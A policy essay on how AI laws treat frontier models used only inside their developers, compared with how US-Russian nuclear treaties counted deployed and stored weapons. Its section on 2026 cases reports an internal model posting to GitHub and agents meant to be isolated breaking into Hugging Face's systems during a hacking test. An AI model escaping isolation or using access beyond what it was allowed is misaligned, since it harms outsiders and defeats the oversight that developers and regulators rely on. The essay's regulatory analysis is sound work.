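A legal scale would work better if it used facts a regulator could check: how many people have access, whether they can fine-tune the model, and whether anyone outside the developer's control holds the weights. The present yes-or-no test could remain as the first step, so that any release to a third party still required a report. Suppose a developer offers a model to 40 partners in March, opens an API to the public in June and publishes the weights in December. The developer would publish a short report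 in March and update it in June to cover misuse by strangers. By November it would have to publish tests in which experts had tried to remove the safeguards by further training.

More steps would give developers more boundaries to exploit. If the June update were due at 10,000 users, a developer might stop at 9,900 or divide its customers between two nearly identical services. The regulator could address the second tactic by counting users across versions of the same model, and a developer that stopped at 9,900 would at least keep its model from the wider public. The release of weights is harder to dispute, because an outsider either has a usable copy or does not. If legislators add only one step to the present definition, it should be for the release of weights.

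## Models used only inside the company that built them

A company can use a frontier model for months before anyone outside has access, and may never release it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives this and later examples, and cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Under California's SB 53, a model that only the company's own staff can use does not count as deployed, so the company does not yet have to publish a transparency report for it.

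Internal use mattered less when models only answered questions. An employee who asked an unreleased chatbot for marketing copy would read the answer first and could discard it. Most of the danger came from strangers misusing the model, which they could do only after release. Companies now connect models to tools that let them run programs, change files and send messages, sometimes without a person approving each step. Such a model can harm outsiders who have never had access to it.

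Companies also use their models to build new ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, made Google's data centres and chip design more efficient and improved the training of Gemini models. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced that month that it had one. If an internal model introduces an error into the code that tests its successor, the company may release the successor without knowing what is wrong with it. Faster research also gives regulators less time to prepare for the next model.

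### The dispute over the EU AI Act

It is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo concludes that it mostly does. The argument depends on the distinction between a general-purpose model and an AI system, which is a model plus the software around it, such as an interface and tools.

There is a strong case that the Act covers systems used only inside the company that built them. It applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the Union, and the definition of putting into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use". A developer that gives its Dublin office a coding assistant therefore appears to put it into service, even if nobody outside the company can use it. The Act also applies to organisations in the Union that use a system, wherever the provider built it, and to foreign companies if people in the Union use the system's output. An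 American company that runs a research system only in California could therefore come under the Act if it sends the results to its staff in Paris.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for systems concern particular uses, such as hiring. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to providers of general-purpose models and depend on the model being placed on the market. The Act's article on scope mentions putting systems into service, but it does not mention putting models into service.

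Pistillo considers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act's definition refers to supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a developer would place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff to use at work. Pistillo accepts that this strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The deforestation regulation's definition was also written for goods such as timber and coffee, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in a law about AI.

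Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. To get much work out of a model, a developer has to build it into a system with tools and access to company files. When staff start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, the developer has then also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models would apply to nearly every serious internal use. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a far more capable general-purpose model.

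However, Recital 97 also contains an exemption, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Even if building the model into an internal system brings it within the Act, the provider is exempt from these duties when both conditions are met.

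The Commission's guidelines take the same middle position. Pistillo quotes them as listing a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market. Freshfields gives a fuller version of this example, with the same limits as the recital. The process must either be essential to something the provider supplies to others or affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission repeats both conditions in its FAQ.

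Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A developer that uses an unreleased model to run its customer support is probably covered, as is one that uses it to sort job applications in Dublin, because that affects the applicants' rights. Using it to summarise staff meetings is probably exempt. AI research is the hardest case. The company could keep selling its current chatbot without the research model, so the model is not essential to any existing product. But if the model writes most of the code for the next chatbot, the company may be unable to launch that product without it. The Commission could settle this by adding research on future commercial models to its examples.

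A developer might also rely on the Act's exemption for models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts has more than one purpose, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

Pistillo draws the boundary between scientific and product-oriented research by looking to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a factory. In AI, scientific research might be training a small model to behave deceptively so that researchers can study it. Using a model to make AI chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that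 scale is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. Purpose is not much better, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product two years later.

Pistillo reads the Act's separate exemption for research and testing before a system enters service as covering work on a model but not work done with it. If a developer fine-tunes a model and then gives it to its engineers to write software, the exemption would cover only the fine-tuning.

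The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with internal use more directly. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also agree to assess risks throughout the model's life and to continue developing or using it only if those risks are acceptable. If the company later releases the model in the Union, these commitments also cover its internal use before release. They do not settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases.

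The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted after Pistillo wrote, replaced paragraph 2 of the article on scope. That paragraph concerns high-risk systems in products that other EU laws regulate, and the arguments above don't depend on it.

### Separate duties in American law

SB 53 leaves internal use out of its definition of "deploy" but gives large developers separate duties for it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment adds that the company must explain why it considers its precautions adequate.

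The statute does not define "extensively", so a company could decide that the word means use by more than 1,000 employees and then let 900 use a model without the review. An outside reader of the framework might object to that number but would have no legal figure to compare it with.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and tells the office about in writing. If a company sends a summary on 31 December and starts using a new model on 2 January, the state may not hear about the model until the end of March. Because the duty covers "any assessment", it applies only if the company has done one.

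The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send summaries to the state instead. SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a company from using a model, even if the summary is alarming. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more generally that transparency alone is not enough.

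The FRONTIER Act imposes similar but stricter duties. The U.S. House of Representatives text omits the word "extensively", so a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally at all. The developer must send summaries every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. For very large developers, the licensed outside organisation must assess internal use as well as release and report at least every six months.

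The bill's emergency power over models that present an imminent catastrophic risk also covers internal use. The Secretary of Commerce would start with a provisional order of up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

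An order could restrict only some work on a model. For example, the Secretary could let staff continue testing it but forbid them to connect it to the internet or use it to train another model. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to any model developed afterwards that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not switch to a close copy. The Secretary would have to separately name any successor the company had finished before the order.

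The Secretary can act only on a danger that somebody reports. A very large developer's outside assessor must refer an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A large developer has no such assessor, but it must send quarterly summaries and pay for an annual audit. A developer in the lowest tier is not required to do either, so if it never released its model, the Secretary would probably learn of a danger only from an incident report or a whistleblower. Requiring the summaries from every developer that uses a frontier model internally would fill much of this gap at little cost.

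### Two cases from 2026

In 2026 a model that OpenAI was using internally posted to GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. In July, OpenAI agents (models that use tools to work towards a goal) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined the attack.

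The table shows the status each law or bill would have given the models, assuming OpenAI trained them with more than 10^26 operations and had not released them. Only two of the four, California's law and the EU AI Act, were in force in July.

| Law or bill | Model that posted to GitHub | Models in the July evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not deployed; in internal use | Not deployed; unclear whether in internal use |
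| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | Deployed, because the developer used it | Probably not deployed, because of the exception for evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act | Not deployed; open to an emergency order if the risk was imminent and catastrophic | The same |
| EU AI Act | On the market only if the use was essential to a product or service for others, or affected people's rights in the Union | Probably exempt as testing before release |

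The GitHub post was not deployment under SB 53, because it gave readers access to the model's output and not to the model. If any published output counted, a company would deploy its model whenever an employee posted a paragraph the model had written. In the EU, OpenAI's system might fall within the scope of the Act if a programmer in Berlin used the post, but the duties for models would still depend on why OpenAI was using the model.

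SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not define internal use, so it is unclear whether testing a model counts. If it does not, a developer could leave the risks of its own hacking tests out of its quarterly summaries. The bill's emergency power avoids this problem because it also covers development.

The EU exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The agents attacked a real company, but OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and a test designed to be isolated is not naturally described as a real-world test just because the isolation failed. If any of the models were already on the EU market, the exemption would not apply to them, and OpenAI would have had continuing duties to manage their systemic risks.

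Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone is a more urgent question, which these classifications don't answer. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other category that might apply covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

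The July breach might fit that category. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their honesty. However, an agent can break through a barrier without deceiving the person who built it. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. The company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so the deadline would have been 4 August.

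The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Had the bill been law, its 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 23 July. Whether the GitHub case counts as loss of control would depend on what OpenAI had allowed the model to do. If staff had given it permission to post, an unsuitable post looks like a mistake, but if they had forbidden it to post, the case for calling it loss of control is much stronger. The bill does not define "loss of control", and the Under Secretary should define it before developers have to decide within three days whether to report.

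California could fix its law by dropping the injury requirement for loss of control when a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems. This would cover incidents like the July breach without requiring a report every time an internal model deletes the wrong file.

### Objections and alternative triggers

Wider coverage could slow research. A developer may test dozens of versions of a model with its own staff before choosing one to release. If internal use counted as deployment, as in New York's original bill, a company that tested 40 versions in a year might have to prepare 40 sets of documents, mostly about models it was about to discard. This is a good argument against treating internal use as deployment, but not against SB 53's summaries, because four summaries a year could cover all 40 versions.

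Developers also have reasons to keep unreleased models secret. If a public report revealed that an internal model was unusually good at finding software flaws, rivals would learn that this was possible and thieves would know which model to steal. Confidential reports to the state reduce this risk, though a government office that holds every developer's reports is also a target. SB 53 limits access to officials with a specific need to know. Confidentiality also prevents outside experts from checking whether a company's assessment is sound, which is a reason to have independent assessors examine it.

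The lack of a clear starting point is harder to deal with. A release has a date, but internal use may begin with two researchers trying a half-finished model and spread from there. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more of them used it over time. A duty that began when the first employee used a model would cover ordinary debugging, while one that began with "extensive" use would let the company choose the date.

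A trigger based on the scale of use could give developers a number to check. Computation is a better measure of scale than the number of employees, because one engineer can run a thousand agents. Suppose a law required a notice once a developer used 10^24 operations in a month to run an unreleased frontier model for its own work. A model with 10^12 active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the developer would reach the threshold at about 5 × 10^11 tokens. If each agent processed 10 million tokens a day, that would take about 1,700 agents working all month.

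That limit would leave researchers free to experiment, but it might not have covered the July evaluation, which involved only about 1,200 agents. A few agents with access to sensitive systems can do more harm than thousands that only summarise documents. Scale is therefore a better guide to how much a company relies on a model, including for research, than to whether the model could harm outsiders.

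Access to other systems is a more direct sign of that second danger. Pistillo does not propose a new trigger, but the argument about building models into systems points towards one, because a model affects the world through its tools and permissions. A law could require a notice when a model can change anything outside a sealed test environment without a person approving each action. Access to the code that trains or monitors other models could also trigger a notice, even if the model cannot reach the internet. Requiring a notice for any tool connection would be too broad, since developers connect models to tools in routine tests.

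The access test should depend on what a model can reach, not just on what its developer has authorised. OpenAI intended the agents in July to be isolated, so a rule based on permission would have required no notice before the attack. Developers cannot give notice of access they do not know about, but they can test the barriers first. A law could require the developer to have an independent tester try to break out of the test environment before a large evaluation of hacking ability.

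Other proposals, such as Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait and California's proposed cap on computing power, specifically target AI research. Both address a risk that a rule about outside access would not cover, although the cap would be hard to audit.

Legislators could keep the present periodic summaries and add these triggers. They could require a confidential notice within two weeks of a developer reaching a set scale of internal use, and another before it gives a model unsupervised access to outside systems or to the code that trains its successor. The developer would not have to publish anything or wait for approval. "Deployed" could keep its present meaning, much as nuclear treaties limit some weapons that they do not classify as deployed.

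## How arms control treaties count deployed and non-deployed weapons

The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow covered weapons that can reach one country from the other. A missile or heavy bomber carries the warhead, the part that explodes, to its target. A missile needs a launcher, which may be an underground silo, a tube in a submarine or a heavy truck. Land-based missiles of this range are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and those on submarines are submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Negotiators could limit launchers, missiles, warheads or some combination, and they chose largely based on what each side could check.

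| Treaty | What it limited | How it counted warheads |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | It did not count them |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified) | Launchers and bombers, with lower limits for multiple-warhead missiles | By type, from flight tests |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each type |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Each country used its own method |
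| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers | The actual number on each missile, and one per bomber |

### From counting launchers to counting warheads

The series began with SALT I in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). SALT I limited launchers because each side could count the other's from satellite photographs of silos under construction and submarines in shipyards, without on-site inspections. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone. That mattered little while most missiles carried one, but both countries were starting to fit theirs with several, each aimed at a different target, so a country could multiply its warheads while staying within SALT I.

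SALT II partly solved the counting problem by using flight tests, because radars and ships could observe how many warheads a missile released. Once any missile of a type had released several warheads in a test, the treaty counted every missile of that type as a multiple-warhead missile. It also treated the highest number tested as the most that type could carry. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but later treaties also counted by type.

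START I capped the total number of warheads, but the countries did not count them individually. Each country counted the other's launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads listed for that type of missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains. This is an attribution rule, which assigns the same number to every item of a type, regardless of what each one carries. For most missiles, the number was the most warheads the type had been tested with, and the text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* applied this automatically to any new type. A country could lower the number by removing warheads, but only from all the ICBMs at a base or all the submarine missiles based on one ocean.

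The assumption that every launcher was full had other odd results besides the empty Peacekeeper silos. The US Navy converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles, yet their 96 old launch tubes still counted as deployed. START attributed eight warheads to each Trident missile, so the tubes added 768 warheads to the US count that the submarines could no longer carry. The US State Department also describes submarine missiles lying side by side in a storage bunker, some counted as "deployed" and others not, because the number of deployed missiles had to match the number of tubes.

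Overcounting of this kind harmed only the owner, who could end it by destroying the launcher. For a silo, that meant digging it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blowing it up to a depth of at least six. The rule required very little trust, which suited two countries that had negotiated most of the treaty as Cold War adversaries.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required far more trust. It limited deployed strategic warheads without defining them, so the United States counted bombs and missiles stored at its bomber bases and Russia did not count its own. The analyst Hans Kristensen noted in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of these weapons from the bases to central storage, where they no longer counted. The two countries had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012, and New START replaced the treaty almost two years earlier.

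### What New START counted as deployed

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The agreement, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, gave each side seven years from its entry into force in February 2011 to come within these limits:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads, made up of those on deployed missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber;
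- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

An item's status depended mainly on where it was and what it contained.

| Item | Deployed | Non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | In or on a deployed launcher | Anywhere else, such as in storage or under repair |
| Launcher | Holds a missile and is not for testing, training or space launches | Empty, or a test launcher even with a missile in it |
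| Heavy bomber | Equipped for nuclear weapons and in neither of the situations in the next column | A test aircraft, or at a repair or production facility |

A missile and its launcher therefore changed status together. If a crew removed an ICBM from its silo for maintenance, both became non-deployed. The missile stopped counting towards the limit of 700 and its warheads towards the limit of 1,550, but the silo still counted towards the limit of 800. The US State Department expected up to two Trident submarines to be in long overhauls at any time with their missiles removed. If each had 24 tubes, 48 missiles would leave the deployed total, but all 48 tubes would still count towards the 800.

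The State Department said these rules were closer to the ordinary meaning of "deployed" than START's had been, but they still departed from it in places. The United States kept old bombers in the Arizona desert, some sealed against dust and sunlight, and a special clause classed them as deployed until the Air Force converted or dismantled them. "Warhead" also had a technical meaning. The treaty counted reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere, whether they carried nuclear or conventional explosives. It did not count decoys on nuclear missiles.

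New weapons entered the count at moments that outsiders had some chance of observing. A missile began to count when it first left its factory, a silo when builders first installed and closed its door, a submarine's missile tubes when the submarine entered the water, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. A country couldn't exclude a finished missile by declaring that it was still being tested or had not reached the armed forces.

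Removing a launcher from the count was much cheaper under New START than under START. The owner could fill a silo with rubble and gravel, or choose another way to disable it. The other country could ask for a demonstration but had no veto. The owner could take a submarine tube out of the count by removing its hatch and some related equipment, without cutting up the vessel. The United States used this method to reduce the tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines from 24 to 20. Letting a country choose its own method saves money but gives its rival more reason to suspect that the change is reversible. Russia was not satisfied with how the United States carried out its conversions, and in March 2019 its ambassador in Washington said that Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States addressed its concerns.

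Detailed definitions also left gaps for new designs. The treaty defined a mobile launcher partly by the "self-propelled device" that carries it, and some critics asked whether a missile on a railway wagon would count, since a locomotive has to pull the wagon. Russia argued that the treaty did not cover some of its new weapons because they did not fit the definitions of a deployed launcher or heavy bomber, but it accepted that the Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle carried on a missile, would count. Either side could raise a new kind of weapon in a joint commission, but the commission could not impose a limit without the other side's agreement.

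### The limits applied to an invented force

Suppose a country has 400 silos, 240 submarine tubes and 60 heavy bombers. It keeps one-warhead missiles in 350 of the silos and four-warhead missiles in 200 of the tubes. Fifty of the bombers are at their air bases, and the other ten are in for repairs.

| | Launchers and bombers | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads counted for each | Warheads counted |
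|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 400 | 350 | 1 | 350 |
| Submarine tubes | 240 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Heavy bombers | 60 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 600 | | 1,200 |
| New START limit | 800 | 700 | | 1,550 |

The country is within all three limits. It would still comply if it filled its 50 empty silos and 40 empty tubes with missiles like the others and returned the ten bombers to their bases. It would then have 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,420 warheads.

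The result changes if negotiators attribute eight warheads to each submarine missile, as START did for the Trident. The 200 deployed submarine missiles carry only 800 warheads but would count as 1,600, more than New START allowed for the whole force. Using all of START's rules would raise the total further, because the 40 empty tubes and 50 empty silos would count as full and the bombers under repair as deployed. All the silos, full and empty, would then count as 400 warheads, and all the tubes as 1,920. If the bombers were American and equipped for long-range cruise missiles, they would count as ten warheads each, or 600 in total. The country's count would be 2,920 warheads instead of 1,200.

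The fall in the limit from 6,000 warheads to 1,550 therefore overstates how far the two countries had to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) puts the fall at 74%, but the two limits use different counting rules. In the example, the change of rules would lower the count by 59% even if the country gave up no weapons.

Counting actual warheads is fairer to a country that has taken some off its missiles, but it takes less account of how quickly the country could put them back. If the submarine missiles in the example have room for eight warheads and carry four, the country could add 800 from storage without building or moving a missile. Its total would rise to 2,000, well above the limit. Under START's rule, the empty spaces would have counted from the beginning, so filling them would not have changed the total.

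The actual American force was closer to the limits than the hypothetical one. In March 2022 the United States had 686 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,515 warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association. The last figure was at the limit, so the United States would have had to remove an old launcher from the count to add a new one.

### One warhead per bomber

New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles but kept an attribution rule for bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although some could carry as many as 20. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day. An actual count would therefore have been zero, even with bombs and cruise missiles in a bunker on the same base.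 The analysis defends a number as low as one by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike and so make the nuclear balance more stable.

Kristensen supported New START but called its practice of counting each bomber as one warhead a "fake" counting rule. He calculated that applying it to the forces of 2010 would have removed about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads from the totals. A base with 22 B-52 bombers would count as 22 warheads even if it stored hundreds. Because New START had no separate limit for each kind of weapon, a country could use the allowance it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast missiles. Each side could therefore deploy more strategic warheads than the Moscow Treaty would have allowed, even though New START's limit was lower.

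The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, which is more sceptical of the treaty, similarly notes that a country already at the lower end of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only 150 warheads, or less than 9%. Under the bomber rule, it might not have to remove any.

If each of the 50 deployed bombers in the invented force has 16 weapons in a bunker nearby, the country has 800 bomber weapons, but the treaty counts only 50. With the 1,150 warheads on its missiles, the country really has 1,950. Had New START attributed ten warheads to each bomber, as START did for many American ones, the country's count would be 1,650, which is 100 over the limit.

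Kristensen reports that, according to US officials, the United States wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers. This explains why the negotiators assigned each bomber a fixed number of warheads, but not why they set that number at one. Inspectors can count bombers just as easily if each counts as ten or twelve warheads, the alternatives Kristensen suggests. The choice of one therefore depends on the argument that bombers are less dangerous than missiles. That argument justifies some discount, but hardly one that leaves hundreds of cruise missiles at a bomber base uncounted.

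### Why empty launchers counted and stored warheads did not

In July 2009 the two presidents planned only two main limits, one for missiles and bombers and the other for their warheads. During the negotiations the two sides added the limit of 800, which included non-deployed launchers and bombers. It was meant to prevent "break-out", in which a country suddenly brings into service weapons it has kept in reserve.

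Suppose the country in the example built another 500 silos, left them empty and stored 500 missiles nearby. Its deployed totals would still be 600 missiles and bombers and 1,200 warheads, but in a crisis it could start filling the silos and nearly double its force. Under the limit of 800, it could build only 100 more silos, so filling every launcher and returning every bomber to service would give it at most 800 deployed missiles and bombers.

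A crew with spare missiles could also reload a launcher after firing it. The United States worried about this in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was deploying missiles on trucks and trains that were hard to find. START therefore limited each side to 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. It defined "rapid reload" as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours or a mobile launcher in less than four.

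New START had no numerical limit on spare missiles, only an agreed statement that neither side should produce, test or deploy systems for rapid reload, which both considered unlikely. The Congressional Research Service points out that a Russian crew would have had to move a spare missile into the field and load it during a nuclear war, which Russia had never practised. By 2010 the United States had also tracked Russia's mobile missiles for 15 years under START. Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, down from the dozens the Soviet Union had once built annually.

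American figures from September 2020 show why the number of launchers mattered more. The United States then had 261 non-deployed Minuteman III missiles but only 57 non-deployed ICBM launchers, so most of its spare missiles had no launcher available. Building more silos for them would have put the country over the limit of 800.

The treaty did not cover stored warheads. A warhead removed from a missile stopped counting, and neither START nor New START tracked where it went. The two presidents had already excluded stored warheads from the talks in April 2009. Warheads are small and kept in closed bunkers where satellites cannot see them, so checking a limit would have required inspectors to enter some of the most secret buildings in each country. Russia refused to open the bunkers at its bomber bases, which suggests it would have refused these inspections too.

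A warhead in a bunker also cannot reach another continent without a missile or bomber to carry it. But limiting launchers provides less protection when deployed missiles have room for more warheads. Kristensen thought Russia had already loaded its missiles nearly to capacity, whereas the United States had unused space and a large reserve of warheads to fill it. The rules therefore left the United States better able to expand its deployed arsenal quickly, which gave Russia some reason to object.

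Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each country has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed on strategic missiles and bombers. That leaves roughly 2,300 on each side. In its 2010 analysis, the United States expected a later treaty to deal with stored warheads, but the two countries never negotiated one.

### The INF Treaty's ban

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole category of American and Soviet missiles, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recalls. It required the two countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, both those in storage and those with military units, along with their launchers. By mid-1991 they had eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles.

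A country could not comply with the INF Treaty by moving its missiles from launchers to a warehouse. If the country in the example had another 150 ICBMs in storage, New START would let it keep them all, provided that it declared them and stored them at permitted sites. A ban like the INF Treaty's would require it to destroy the 150 as well as the 550 in silos and submarines.

A complete ban is also easier to enforce in one respect. Under New START, an inspector who found a missile in a shed had to check whether its owner had declared it at that location. Once the INF Treaty's deadline had passed, a single banned missile was evidence of a violation, whether or not it was ready to fire. The ban still depended on definitions, especially of a missile's range, and it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile with a prohibited range.

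Even the INF Treaty did not require the two countries to destroy the nuclear charges, which they could remove, along with the guidance equipment, before destroying the missiles. Eliminating both deployed and non-deployed missiles was practical because both governments were willing to give up that category of weapon. Neither was willing to give up its long-range missiles, so New START needed rules about how many each could keep and in what condition.

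### How the two sides checked the count

New START's checks began with a shared database in which each country declared the numbers, types and locations of its weapons and updated the data every six months. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number. The original START treaty had required unique identifiers only for mobile ICBMs.

Between updates, the two governments sent each other notifications. Each had five days to report that it had removed a missile from its launcher. Each also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, which allowed the other side to watch for it by satellite. Neither could interfere with the other's satellites or use concealment to prevent satellite checks of compliance, although ordinary shelters and cover at ICBM bases were allowed.

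These records made it possible to police non-deployed missiles without limiting their number. Non-deployed missiles were allowed only at certain kinds of site, such as storage depots, repair facilities and test ranges, or in transit for up to 30 days. If inspectors found one at a site that did not match its entry in the database, the country that owned it had broken the treaty, however few missiles it had. To build a secret reserve, a country would have had to keep every missile in it away from all declared sites, from the factory onwards.

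Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for ICBMs, submarines or bombers. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, at places that might hold only non-deployed weapons. There, inspectors checked spare missiles or confirmed that the owner had converted or destroyed a launcher. Inspectors could also return to closed sites to check that nobody was using them for banned purposes.

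At a missile base, a Type One inspection worked as follows:

1. The host gave the inspectors a list showing how many warheads it had put on each missile at the base.
2. The inspectors then chose one missile.
3. The host opened the front of the missile, with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the list. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, they could confirm this with radiation detectors.

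The host had to declare how many warheads each missile carried before it knew which one the inspectors would open. Suppose the country in the example secretly put eight warheads instead of four on 20 of its 200 submarine missiles, gaining 80 warheads. If the other side used all ten of its yearly Type One inspections on randomly chosen missiles among the 200, it would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If the country had overloaded only two missiles, the chance would be about 10%, but it would have gained only eight warheads.

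In practice the chance of detection would have been lower, because inspectors also had to visit other bases and could not open missiles on submarines at sea. Still, cheating on a scale that mattered would have carried a serious risk, and a country caught once would have had to explain its entire declaration. Each side declared its own total and the other tested parts of it, so inspections did not give either side an independent total.

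New START dropped some of START's more intrusive methods. Under START, each country could station monitors permanently outside the other's assembly plant for mobile missiles. The site was fenced, and the monitors measured every large vehicle that left through its single gate. New START replaced this with the 48-hour notices. The change was reasonable in 2010, when relations were better and Russia was building few missiles, but it made the treaty depend more on regular visits and honest declarations.

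### Suspension, expiry and what followed

The visits stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for another five years, the longest extension its text allowed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking Moscow's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped the data exchanges the treaty required.

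The treaty's limits therefore stayed in force for its last three years, but without most of the checks on them. Satellites could still show silos, submarines and bombers, so a large increase in launchers would have been hard to hide. But they were of little use for checking the number of warheads on each missile, which was the basis of New START's count. START's attribution rule would have been easier to verify without inspections, because it needed only the number of launchers and the number of warheads listed for each type.

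In September 2025 Russia proposed that it and the United States observe New START's main limits for one more year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Trump called New START a "bad deal" and said he wanted a modernised treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate, given China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

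American and Russian negotiators discussed the expiry in Abu Dhabi that week. The Kremlin said they had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly, and the two countries restored a high-level military link suspended since 2021. Axios reported that they had also discussed observing the old limits informally for at least six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that any extension would have to be formal. According to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026), he said on 28 September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because such detailed negotiations take a long time.

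Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. There was no timetable either, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals.

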